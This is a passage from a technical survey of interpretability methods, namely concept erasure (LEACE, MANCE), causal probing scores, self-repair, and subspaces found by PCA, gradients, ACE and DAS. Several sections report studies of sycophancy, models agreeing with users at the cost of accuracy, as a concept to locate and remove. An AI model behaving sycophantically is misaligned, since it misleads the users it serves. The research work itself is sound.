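The fraction estimates how much of the concept h contains, discounting noise that the coordinates share. LEACE then moves h along δ by that amount. The two classes then have the same average, and no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activation. Of all the linear maps (plus a constant) with this guarantee, LEACE makes the smallest mean squared change to h.

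The small dataset used earlier, in which X₂ = X₁ + Z and Z is the concept, shows how LEACE differs from an orthogonal projection. Projecting out the second coordinate turns (X₁, X₂) into (X₁, 0), while LEACE turns it into (X₁, X₁). Both remove Z completely, but the projection also deletes the copy of X₁ in the second coordinate, so its mean squared change is 2, compared with 1 for LEACE.

Suppose the target readout is X₂ − X₁ and the control readout is X₂. On the original inputs, both operations have an off-target ratio of 1 because they move the activation along the same direction. The ratios differ when the control is measured on prompts where the concept doesn't arise, so that Z = 0 and X₂ = X₁. LEACE leaves these activations unchanged, so its ratio is infinite, while the projection still deletes X₁ and has a ratio of about 1.4. LEACE's advantage depends on the covariance being the same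 on the new prompts. Its guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, and later layers of a network are not linear.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well different operations change one concept and leave another unchanged. They used Wikipedia sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the control was that of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

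Canby and colleagues scored each intervention with validation probes, which are classifiers trained on separate data to predict the two properties from the activations. They made the properties statistically independent in that data so that a probe for one property couldn't rely on the other. The scores use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

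- Completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's output after the intervention and the ideal output. For a counterfactual intervention, the ideal is certainty about the new value. For a removal, it is equal probability for every value, and they rescale the distance so that the score runs from 0 to 1.
- Selectivity is 1 minus the distance between the control probe's outputs before and after, divided by the largest distance possible.
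- Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS/(C + S).

For example, if the subject probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after an intervention meant to turn plural into singular, completeness is 0.8. If the intervention was meant to remove grammatical number, completeness for the same output is only 0.4.

The removal methods were INLP and RLACE. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier and projects out its direction, while RLACE searches for a small subspace whose removal keeps linear classifiers from recovering the concept. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers but moves the activation to the opposite side of each classifier's decision boundary. The nonlinear methods, FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, use the gradient of a small neural network trained as a probe to change the activation, with a limit on how far each entry may move. This table gives the results for BERT's final layer at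 each method's most reliable strength. In the last column, completeness is the target effect and lost selectivity is the off-target effect.

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | C / (1 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear counterfactual) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| FGSM (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.5 |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 1.3 |
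| PGD (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| RLACE (linear removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 1.3 |

With every method, stronger interventions were more complete but less selective. INLP and FGSM have the same ratio, although INLP is only about a third as complete. An intervention with a completeness of 0.01 and a selectivity of 0.999 has a ratio of 10, the same as one with 0.90 and 0.91. Their reliabilities, which are the harmonic means of completeness and selectivity, are 0.02 and 0.90. An intervention that does nothing gets almost zero on the harmonic mean, but 50% on RAVEL's average of Cause and Iso. However, the harmonic mean gives the same score, 0.67, to a half-complete intervention with no side effects and a complete one with a selectivity of 0.5.

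AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between their completeness scores comes from the operation, not the subspace. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal scores poorly because no English sentence has a subject without number, so the validation probes never trained on anything like the resulting activations. The scoring rule may also understate how well removal works. If a probe gave confident answers that were right only half the time, the information would be gone, but completeness would still be low because it depends on the confidence of each answer.

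Counterfactual interventions are not always more reliable than removal. In Pythia-1.4B, the removal method INLP had a reliability of 0.841, while AlterRep, a linear counterfactual method, had only 0.597. Nonlinear counterfactual methods were the most reliable in GPT-2, all three Pythia models, and BERT's first nine layers. AlterRep did better in BERT's last three layers, perhaps because information has to be in linear form just before the output.

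More reliable interventions generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb. But the nonlinear methods damaged that choice most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was much lower. A large effect on the target is therefore weak evidence that an intervention is precise. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) later applied the same scores to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its new method, HDMI, achieved perfect completeness and was usually more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD.

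### Activations that the network never produces

An intervention can combine values that never occur together. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.4r from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. They also measured the shift for three common methods: adding a difference of averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and interchange interventions with a trained subspace. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples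 were from each other.

Some of this divergence is harmless. Later layers may be unaffected by movement in the direction the activation moved, or may use only the sign of a coordinate, which the intervention left unchanged. Divergence is harmful when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the same kind.

Grant and colleagues give a small example in which a classifier feeds four numbers to three units that output zero unless their input is positive, and returns "A" if the units' total output is above zero. A researcher adds the difference between the A and B averages to the B activation (0, 0, 1, 0), giving (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The classifier now returns "A", as predicted. But the total output comes entirely from a unit that outputs zero for every natural A and B activation, so the experiment seems to confirm a mechanism that the network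 doesn't use.

Moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations makes the effect disappear. That mixture, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is the average of the two natural A activations, and the classifier's total for it is zero. The network therefore doesn't classify even the average of class A as A, which is a reason to be cautious about mean ablation too.

Off-distribution activations can distort either effect in a specificity ratio. A hidden pathway can increase the target effect by producing the predicted answer, or increase the off-target effect by disrupting unrelated computations. It can also make the off-target effect look too small. In an extension of the example, the altered activation has no unwanted effect in one context but changes the answer to a third class, "C", in another. Control prompts that include only the first context would miss this damage.

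Grant and colleagues propose a counterfactual latent loss to keep interventions closer to natural activations. They average natural activations that have the concept values the intervention should produce. While training the subspace, they penalise the distance and angle between the altered activation and this average. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence from natural activations without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training with only a version of this loss cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the subspaces transferred better to classes left out of training.

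The method reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell them apart. The transfer result comes only from simple synthetic data. Because the loss pulls activations towards an average, it could also fail in networks like their small classifier, where the average belongs to the wrong class.

### MANCE: removing a concept along the manifold

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, apply a similar idea to concept removal. They assume that natural activations lie near a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and try to keep each edit on that surface. Their method repeats these steps:

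1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept, and find the direction in which each activation most affects its prediction.
2. Find the activation's nearest natural neighbours and run PCA on them. The leading directions approximate the manifold near that point.
3. Keep only the part of the concept direction that lies along these local directions, giving more weight to those in which the neighbours vary most.
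4. Move the activation along the result, by no more than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

The method retrains the concept network every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can leave a subtler one. A variant, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a projection that removes the main difference between the two classes' covariances.

Avitan and colleagues tested 119 settings. Thirty-nine combined 13 language models with three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), and 80 combined 40 facial attributes in an image model with two sets of control attributes. They capped the loss of accuracy on the control concepts and compared how much of the target concept remained. This avoids a problem with dividing the target effect by the off-target effect, which can give a high score to an edit that does almost nothing. The table shows how many percentage points more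 accurate a newly trained nonlinear probe was than always guessing the majority class, and how many of the 39 language settings stayed within the cap.

| Method | Control loss of at most 1 point | At most 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |
| MANCE++ without the manifold constraint | 5.7 (20) | 9.8 (30) |

LEACE left a lot of nonlinear information behind, while MANCE++ removed nearly all that the probe could find. MANCE++ helped least with sycophancy, which linear methods had already erased. Staying on the manifold does not separate concepts that vary together along it. In the image settings, MANCE++ stayed within the one-point cap for 39 of 40 attributes when the controls were the least correlated with the target, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated.

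The evidence for the manifold constraint is weaker than the last row suggests. That version dropped both the projection onto local directions and the limit on each edit, so the limit may account for some of the gain. Avitan and colleagues also used the test results to choose the best round of each iterative method, which favours methods with many rounds over LEACE's single step. The comparison with Obliviator, the previous best nonlinear method, is unclear because one table has Obliviator within the one-point cap in 13 language settings and another has it within the cap in all 39. All these results are probe scores, and nobody has yet shown that MANCE gives better ratios for a model's own behaviour.

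### Self-repair

Later layers often make up for part of what an ablation removes. Researchers first noticed this in GPT-2 small, where "backup" attention heads became more active after they ablated the heads that normally supplied a name. Later work called it the Hydra effect. A systematic study by Rushing and Nanda in 2024 concluded that this self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

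Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of it is present before the ablation. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons by different doses and measured how much other, mostly later, components contributed to the verdict at each one. Between −1 and +1, the contribution E was close to a straight line:

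E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the dose, "own" is the contribution at a dose of zero, and γ is the slope. A negative slope means that the component works against the neurons' signal even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like repair.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines predicted the effects of doses left out of the fit with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a backup that switches on only after serious damage, at least in this task. But the researchers chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

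In Pythia-410M, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so as the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text. Backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not reproduce this increase. The loss of suppression fits the counterweight account, but the backup response seems to depend on an indirect connection.

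If self-repair restores more of the target behaviour than of the control, the off-target ratio falls. The lower ratio is right for predicting what the ablation will do, but it understates how much the subspace contributes.

A random comparison subspace may not trigger the same repair, which would make the null ratio too low as well. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) supports this concern. It compared ablations of an image model's blocks with random disturbances of the same size, and found that compensation depended on what the block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

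One remedy is to find the backups and ablate them too. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by the effect of ablating them in combination with others. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% to 97% of the time, whether the replacement was zeros, means, resampled values or random noise. Ablating heads one at a time did so only 60% to 75% of the time, and zero ablation did worst. The control task may also use the backup heads, so a researcher who ablates them needs to measure the off-target effect again.

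## Subspaces found by PCA and by gradients

The ratio also depends on how the researcher found the subspace. PCA and gradient methods compute one directly, without training it. PCA finds the directions along which activations vary most, while gradient methods find the directions in which a small change most affects an output. In the linear case, the effect of removing a direction is the product of how much activations vary along it and how sensitive the output is to it, so each method uses only one of the two factors.

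### Three ways to use PCA

The simplest version applies PCA to raw activations. The researcher runs the model on N texts, stores the activations as the rows of a matrix H, subtracts the average row, and computes the covariance matrix Σ = HᵀH/N. The k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the subspace, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. PCA uses no labels, so it finds whatever differs most between the texts, which may be their topic or the position of the token.

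A second version applies PCA to the class means, which are the average activations for each value of the concept. Averaging cancels most of the unrelated variation if the classes are otherwise alike. With c classes, PCA finds at most c − 1 directions, so for singular and plural it finds only the line between the two averages.

The third version applies PCA to contrast differences. The researcher takes pairs such as "The dogs in the park" and "The dog in the park" and subtracts one activation from the other. The result depends heavily on whether the researcher subtracts the average difference before applying PCA. If changing singular to plural always moved the activation by the same vector, PCA without this step would return that vector, while PCA with it would find no variation.

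Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared the activations of three models before and after alignment training. Capturing 95% of the squared length of the differences took 12 to 17 directions without subtracting the average difference, and 76 to 80 after subtracting it. The average difference was also largely the same on control prompts, so the leading direction wasn't specific to the behaviour under study.

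A direction can have large variance without the model using it for the target. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the direction with by far the most variance had no effect on the target readout. Large variance can also mean that many behaviours depend on the direction. For example, removing the top principal component of GPT-2 or Qwen badly damages predictions in general. PCA on raw activations therefore risks combining a small target effect with a large off-target effect.

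### A subspace for counting characters

Class means worked well in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters have appeared since the last break, although it receives only tokens.

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance, and the averages form a twisted curve within them. A linear regression can still predict the count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, so a single direction is enough to read the count fairly accurately. But removing only that direction would probably leave much of the representation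 in place.

They ablated the character-count subspace by setting the coordinates in the leading directions to zero at one early layer. They compared this with ablating a random subspace of the same rank, and measured the loss separately for line breaks and all other tokens. Ablating the character-count subspace had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. The design covers both kinds of specificity, because the random subspace can be used to compute a null ratio and the other tokens an off-target ratio.

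They also replaced the count instead of deleting it. In one prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Replacing only the activation's components along the six directions with their average values for a different count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Like other interchange interventions, this gives stronger evidence than an ablation about what the subspace contains.

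Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found by PCA may not be dedicated to one concept, because many other features may share its directions through superposition. They consider the ablation more justified here because the character-count subspace is active on most tokens, and superposition works best for features that are rarely active. That defence is weaker for a concept like "plural subject", which matters for only some predictions. The control is also easy because most tokens have nothing to do with position. A harder control would be another task that depends on position, such as aligning the columns of a table.

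### Variance order and causal order

Researchers often keep the first few principal components because they assume these matter most. Nakamura tested this assumption on three models by comparing each model before and after alignment training, projecting out the leading directions of the differences, and measuring one behaviour. In all three models, removing enough of these directions affected the behaviour much more than removing a random subspace of the same rank.

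The directions had the same order by variance as by causal effect in Gemma-2-9B, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama, the direction ranked second by variance had almost no effect when removed alone, and the total effect did not grow steadily as Nakamura removed more directions. A researcher who used the variances to choose the rank could therefore include directions that contribute only side effects, or stop before reaching ones that matter.

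### Low necessity in a study of sycophancy

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They asked Gemma-2-9B to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For each of 948 situations, they subtracted the activation for a neutral character from the activation for each sycophantic one, and applied PCA to the differences. The subtraction was important because the character changed the activation only slightly. After the subtraction, a clustering algorithm separated the three kinds of sycophancy perfectly.

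They then projected out the leading directions at the last token of the prompt and compared the model's next-token distribution with the original one. Their score was

necessity = (KL for the chosen subspace − KL for a random one) / (KL for zeroing the whole layer − KL for a random one).

With 32 directions, the highest score at any layer was 0.063 for warmth, 0.044 for conflict avoidance and 0.011 for approval-seeking. Adding the directions to a neutral run was more effective. Eight directions reproduced 98% of the approval-seeking shift on average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. The averages for warmth (86%) and conflict avoidance (40%) are hard to interpret because their standard deviations are about 230 percentage points. Jain and colleagues conclude that the directions are a compact summary of each mode but that the model also stores the information elsewhere.

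The low necessity scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. Zeroing a whole layer destroys far more than sycophancy, so the denominator includes damage to the model's general ability to write. A subspace that carried all the warmth and nothing else could still score far below 1. A better denominator would be the KL divergence between the sycophantic and neutral runs, which measures how much sycophancy there was to remove.

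To check whether the choice of PCA explained the low scores, the researchers also used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions instead of those with the most variance. At layer 22, the scores for warmth and conflict avoidance hardly changed. The score for approval-seeking rose about eightfold, from 0.008 to 0.068, though the paper reports a fourfold increase.

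This check may not be fully independent, because standard ICA software first selects the leading principal components and then computes new axes within the subspace they span. If Jain and colleagues used it this way, PCA and ICA gave the same 32-dimensional subspace, and projecting it out should have had the same effect. The change for approval-seeking would then need another explanation. Perhaps the ICA directions were not at right angles, so the projection formula removed the wrong amount.

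The study also reports a "specificity ratio" for individual attention heads:

specificity = KL after setting the head's output to zero / KL after setting it to its average.

This ratio compares two ways of removing the same head, so it is neither an off-target ratio nor a null ratio. One head in layer 30 scored between 13 and 23. In layer 22, one head scored between 8.2 and 10.8 for the three modes, while another scored between 0.30 and 0.36.

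A high score is evidence that later layers depend on the head's constant output. If zeroing a head does ten times as much damage as using its average, then the average replaces most of what the head contributes. Jain and colleagues interpret a high score the opposite way, as a sign that the head carries information that its average can't replace. The score's denominators, the KL values for the average, are also tiny. For the layer 22 head with the high scores, they must be below 0.0005, because zeroing gives KL values of only 0.002 to 0.005.

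A second ratio in the study comes closer to measuring specificity. It divides the effect of ablating a head when the model plays one sycophantic character by the average effect when it plays the other two. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 scored above 1.5 for warmth, and none did for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. The layer 30 head with the highest scores on the first ratio scored only 2.34 for warmth on the second.

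### The gradient procedure

Gradient methods start from the output. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an output f, such as the logit difference between "are" and "is".
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of f with respect to the activation at the chosen layer and position.
3. Scale each gradient to length one, so that no prompt dominates, and stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix G.
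4. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of G, and keep the first r right singular vectors. These are the r directions that capture the most squared length across the rows.

If the output depended linearly on the activation, every gradient would be the same and one direction would be enough. In a real network, the gradient changes from prompt to prompt, so the researcher has to choose the rank r. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) try ranks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* and choose the smallest that captures at least 90% of the squared length of gradients from separate prompts.

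This method has the opposite weakness to PCA. It can pick out a direction to which the output is very sensitive but along which activations hardly vary. Pushing the activation far in that direction would change the output a lot, but removing the small variation normally there would do almost nothing.

### Weighting gradients by activity

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, combined activity and sensitivity in a method called principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). For an activation a, let c be a vector that describes how the output responds to it. In the simplest case, c is the gradient. The relevance of a subspace with basis U is

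R = (Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc),

which estimates how much the part of a inside the subspace contributes to the output. The subspace with the highest average relevance consists of the leading eigenvectors of the average of acᵀ + caᵀ. If c equals a, this becomes PCA without subtracting the mean.

They tested the method on image-recognition networks. For each image, they ranked patches by importance using only the part of the activation along one direction. They then covered the patches in that order and measured how quickly the network's score for the correct class fell. Lower numbers mean a faster fall and a better direction.

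| Direction used | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| PRCA | 5.36 | 3.84 |
| PCA | 7.92 | 6.64 |
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 |
| No restriction | 5.97 | 3.75 |

In NFNet-F0, the direction of greatest variance did worse than a random one in a test that covers parts of the image, which is good evidence that PCA can miss what a network uses. However, the test does not ablate the direction, so it does not measure an ablation's specificity.

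PRCA is also better suited to explaining a high score than to finding a contrast. If the gradient g is the same for every input, the matrix becomes āgᵀ + gāᵀ, where ā is the average activation. Its leading eigenvector lies halfway between the directions of ā and g. The matrix then does not depend on how activations vary around their average, and that variation distinguishes singular from plural.

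### Algorithmic Core Extraction

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, presents a method that uses this variation. Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE) starts with the matrix H of activations, after subtracting their average, and a matrix J whose rows are the gradients of the task outputs. Each entry of HJᵀ is the dot product of one activation with one gradient, which gives a first-order estimate of how that activation's departure from the average affects the output. ACE then takes the SVD

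HJᵀ = USVᵀ.

Each column of U is a pattern across inputs. ACE converts the first r columns into directions in activation space by computing HᵀUᵣ. These directions span the "core", and the projection onto it is QQᵀ, where the columns of Q are an orthonormal basis for the core.

If every gradient equals g, the core is the single direction HᵀHg, which is the covariance-weighted gradient from the linear case, up to a constant. If g also comes from a least-squares fit that separates two classes, the core is the difference between the class averages.

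ACE reduces to PCA when JᵀJ is proportional to the identity matrix, that is, when the outputs are equally sensitive to every direction. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of HJᵀJHᵀ, which is then proportional to HHᵀ. Multiplying the eigenvectors of HHᵀ by Hᵀ gives the principal components. PCA is therefore a reasonable substitute for ACE to the extent that sensitivity is spread evenly, or that the high-variance directions are also the sensitive ones.

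Schiffman calls a core sufficient if the model still performs the task when only the core remains, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance. For subject-verb agreement, ACE found a single direction in each of six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The measure was AUC, which here is the probability that a prompt with a plural subject gets a higher score for plural verbs than a prompt with a singular subject. Guessing gives 0.5.

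The original AUC was between 0.81 and 0.93. Keeping only the core direction raised it to between 0.92 and 1.00, and removing that direction lowered it to between 0.10 and 0.24. This is well below chance, so removing the direction did more than erase the information, probably because the prompts contained a second noun of the opposite number, as in "The key to the cabinets". With the subject's number gone, the remaining activation may have favoured agreement with the second noun.

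Tests of necessity and sufficiency do not measure damage to other behaviours. A direction could pass both tests for agreement and also carry tense. Neither PCA nor ACE uses the control behaviour to choose directions, so a good off-target ratio is partly luck. A researcher could also collect gradients for the control and remove their directions from the target subspace. In the linear case, this would eliminate the off-target effect but make the ablation less complete whenever the two behaviours overlap.

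### ACE and PCA at the same rank

Schiffman's most direct comparison uses the indirect object identification task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A core at the last token was sufficient, but removing it left the AUC at 0.80 or higher in every model. Schiffman therefore extracted a second core at the repeated name ("John") and removed both. This table compares removing both cores with removing PCA and random subspaces of the same ranks at the same places.

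| Model | Directions removed | ACE | PCA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 16 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 49 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Large | 62 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 143 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 108 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The PCA subspaces were sufficient on their own, with an AUC of at least 0.97, but the rest of the activation was nearly sufficient without them. It is easier to find a subspace that contains enough of the information than one that contains all of it.

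The ACE column is uniform because Schiffman chose the layers and the smallest ranks at which removing the ACE cores brought the AUC down to 0.55 or less on these same prompts, and did not do the same for PCA. On new names and sentences, removing the ACE cores gave AUCs between 0.53 and 0.69, so ACE's advantage was real but smaller than the table suggests. On a third set of prompts, Schiffman compared the two methods only in the GPT-2 models, where ACE gave AUCs of 0.52 to 0.55 and PCA gave 0.70 to 0.92.

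The inputs also differed. ACE used differences between paired prompts in which only the repeated name changed, while PCA used the unpaired activations. Part of ACE's advantage may come from the pairing instead of the gradients. PCA on the same paired differences would have been a fairer comparison.

### A subspace that moved answer labels

A gradient subspace is specific to the output that the researcher differentiates, which may not be the concept. Gao and colleagues found a clear case in multiple-choice questions about social norms, where the model classified a behaviour as taboo, normal or expected by answering A, B or C. They built steering vectors from average differences in activation, for example from "taboo" towards "expected", while C stood for "expected". They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

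If a vector carried the meaning "expected", it should raise the probability of whichever letter now stood for "expected", but it mostly raised the probability of C. To find which part of the vector was responsible, the researchers collected gradients of the logit differences between the three letters and used the SVD procedure to find subspaces of rank 4 to 16. They split each steering vector into parts inside and outside the subspace and added each part separately. The effects below are changes in the difference between the probability of the target answer and that of the answer the model was steered away from, averaged over four models and five reassignments.

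| Vector added | Share of squared length | Effect following the old letters | Effect following the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole steering vector | 100% | 0.215 | 0.018 |
| Part inside the subspace | 15.4% | 0.207 | 0.011 |
| Part outside the subspace | 84.6% | 0.002 | 0.006 |

The part inside the subspace had less than a sixth of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of its effect on the old letters. With the original assignment, a researcher couldn't have told that this was an effect on letters, because the letter and the meaning always changed together. An off-target test could have made the mistake worse, because ablating the subspace might not change performance on a control task without lettered answers, which would produce a high ratio for "social norms".

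The part of the vector inside the subspace kept most of the whole vector's effect even with answer labels other than A, B and C. It had 95% of the effect with X, Y and Z, and 83% with 1, 2 and 3. But the whole vector's effect on log-probability fell from 2.94 with A, B and C to 1.45 with X, Y and Z and 0.39 with 1, 2 and 3. The effect on the old letters also fell by 98% when the researchers built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and answer options appeared.

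Random directions inside the subspace had an average effect of only 0.009 on the old letters, so the steering vector's particular direction mattered too. The random directions changed the distribution over answers almost as much as the steering vector's component did, but some pushed towards the target letter and others away from it, so their signed effects were small on average. The null ratio of about 23 implied by that average is therefore misleading.

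Steering vectors sometimes follow the meaning of the options more than their letters. This happened with Qwen2.5-7B in a fuller test that also varied the order of the options and their symbols. It also happened on average across the four models on another dataset, which asked whether actions were bad, acceptable or good. The researchers used different layers and steering strengths for that dataset, so the reason for the contrast is unclear.

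The same problem could affect subject-verb agreement, where a subspace built from gradients of "are" minus "is" might carry a preference between those two words rather than grammatical number. The risk is probably greater close to the output. In the social-norms experiment, the vectors followed the meaning slightly more than the letters halfway through the models, but followed the letters more at three quarters of the depth. Schiffman's agreement directions also come from late layers. But reversing them during text generation produced errors such as "we has", even though "has" was not part of the original measure. This is evidence that the directions carry more than a preference between specific words. Measuring the ablation's effect on verbs that were not used to compute the gradients would test this more directly.

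### Saturation and locality

A gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change, while an ablation is often a large one, so a gradient can underestimate an ablation's effect when the output probability is saturated. Suppose a direction contributes all of a logit difference of 5 between "are" and "is", and the model chooses only between these two words. The probability of "are" is then 0.993, and its gradient with respect to the logit difference is only 0.0066. Multiplying this gradient by 5 predicts that removing the direction will lower the probability by 0.033, but it actually falls by 0.493, to 0.5. The gradient is small because the probability is close to 1, even though this direction is entirely responsible for raising it above 0.5.

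Using the logit difference as the output avoids saturation in the final softmax, but not inside the network. An attention head that puts nearly all its weight on the subject will barely respond to a small change in the activation, though a large one might redirect it. One remedy is to average the gradient at many points along the straight line from the original activation to the ablated one. This average, multiplied by the change in the activation, approaches the exact change in the output as the number of points grows.

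The other consequence is locality, meaning that a gradient's predictions become less reliable further from the point where it was computed. Gao and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in logit differences for steering vectors of different strengths. The R² was about 0.9 at strengths of 0.2 and 0.4, but fell to 0.68 at 0.8, the strength in their main experiments. The gradients were still useful at that strength but would not be a good substitute for measuring each effect.

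*The Gradient-Causal Gap* (Ye, 2026) reports a larger discrepancy. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers and tested them on longer lists than they had seen in training. For each of 20 components (attention heads and MLP blocks), Ye compared the size of the loss gradient with the accuracy lost when the component's output was replaced by its average. The average rank correlation over ten networks was 0.73 for reversing and 0.32 for sorting. In one sorting network it was −0.11.

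In that network, removing two components with low gradients reduced accuracy from 65% to 33%, while removing two with high gradients raised it to 68.5%. This contrast is less surprising given that Ye had selected the low-gradient components partly because ablating them did a lot of damage, and that the network had the lowest correlation of the ten. Across nine sorting networks, the effect of removing high-gradient components on accuracy for lists of familiar length ranged from a gain of 9 percentage points to a loss of 39.

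The correlations are better evidence than the single example, but they don't directly test gradient subspaces. Ye measured gradients with respect to a component's weights, which show how training would change the component. The procedures described above use gradients with respect to activations, and they keep the direction of each gradient as well as its size. Ye's networks also had only four layers. Even so, the weak correlation for sorting is a good reason to treat a gradient subspace as a candidate until an ablation shows that the model depends on it.

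## Subspaces learned by probes and by distributed alignment search

Researchers can train a subspace instead of computing one. A probe learns to predict the concept from the activation without using the network's output, so it can find a direction that the model never uses. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a subspace until swapping it between inputs changes the output as intended. This training goal is close to the numerator of a specificity ratio, but DAS can find a direction that changes the output more than the model's own activations do.

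A linear probe predicts the concept as wᵀh + b, where h is the activation and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one. A probe with several outputs has several weight vectors, which span a subspace.

### The DAS algorithm

DAS starts from a causal model, which is a short description of how the task might work. For agreement, it could be that the number of the subject determines the verb. The algorithm then has six steps:

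1. Choose a layer, a token position and a rank k. Pair each base input with a source input, and use the causal model to work out the new answer. With "The dogs in the park" as the base and "The dog in the park" as the source, it is "is".
2. Start with a random matrix R that has k orthonormal columns, and keep the network's own weights fixed.
3. Run both inputs, and replace the base activation with h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base).
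4. Let the remaining layers run and compute a loss. This is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the log-probability of the new answer.
5. Adjust R in the direction that lowers the loss, and make its columns orthonormal again.
6. Repeat over many pairs, then test the subspace on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the causal model predicts. If 170 of 200 swaps produce the predicted verb, the IIA is 85%. IIA measures whether a subspace controls the answer, but not whether it controls anything else. Swapping the whole activation can score 100%, so RAVEL also tests whether a swap changes other attributes.

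The Bau Lab teaching page *Distributed Alignment Search* explains that DAS assumes each causal variable has its own linear subspace, at right angles to those of other independent variables. Superposition makes this assumption doubtful, but some restriction is necessary. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that any network can be aligned with any algorithm if unrestricted nonlinear maps replace the linear map R.

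### Why an accurate probe can miss what the model uses

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way that a probe goes wrong. They consider regression probes, which predict a number by minimising squared error. If the axes are the principal components of the activations, the weight on each component v is

w_v = cov(v, f) / (σ_v² + λ/n),

where f is the target, σ_v² is the variance along v, and n is the number of examples. The penalty λ discourages large weights. Ridge regression uses a positive λ, while an unregularised probe has λ = 0.

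Without the penalty, dividing by a small variance inflates the weight. Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A component that the model uses has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its weight is 0.5. Another component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and no real relationship with the target. Sampling noise still gives it a covariance of about 0.00011 with the target, and dividing by its variance of 0.0001 produces a weight of about 1.1. The probe's direction is then mostly noise. Setting λ = 10,000 reduces the two weights to 0.22 and 0.00009.

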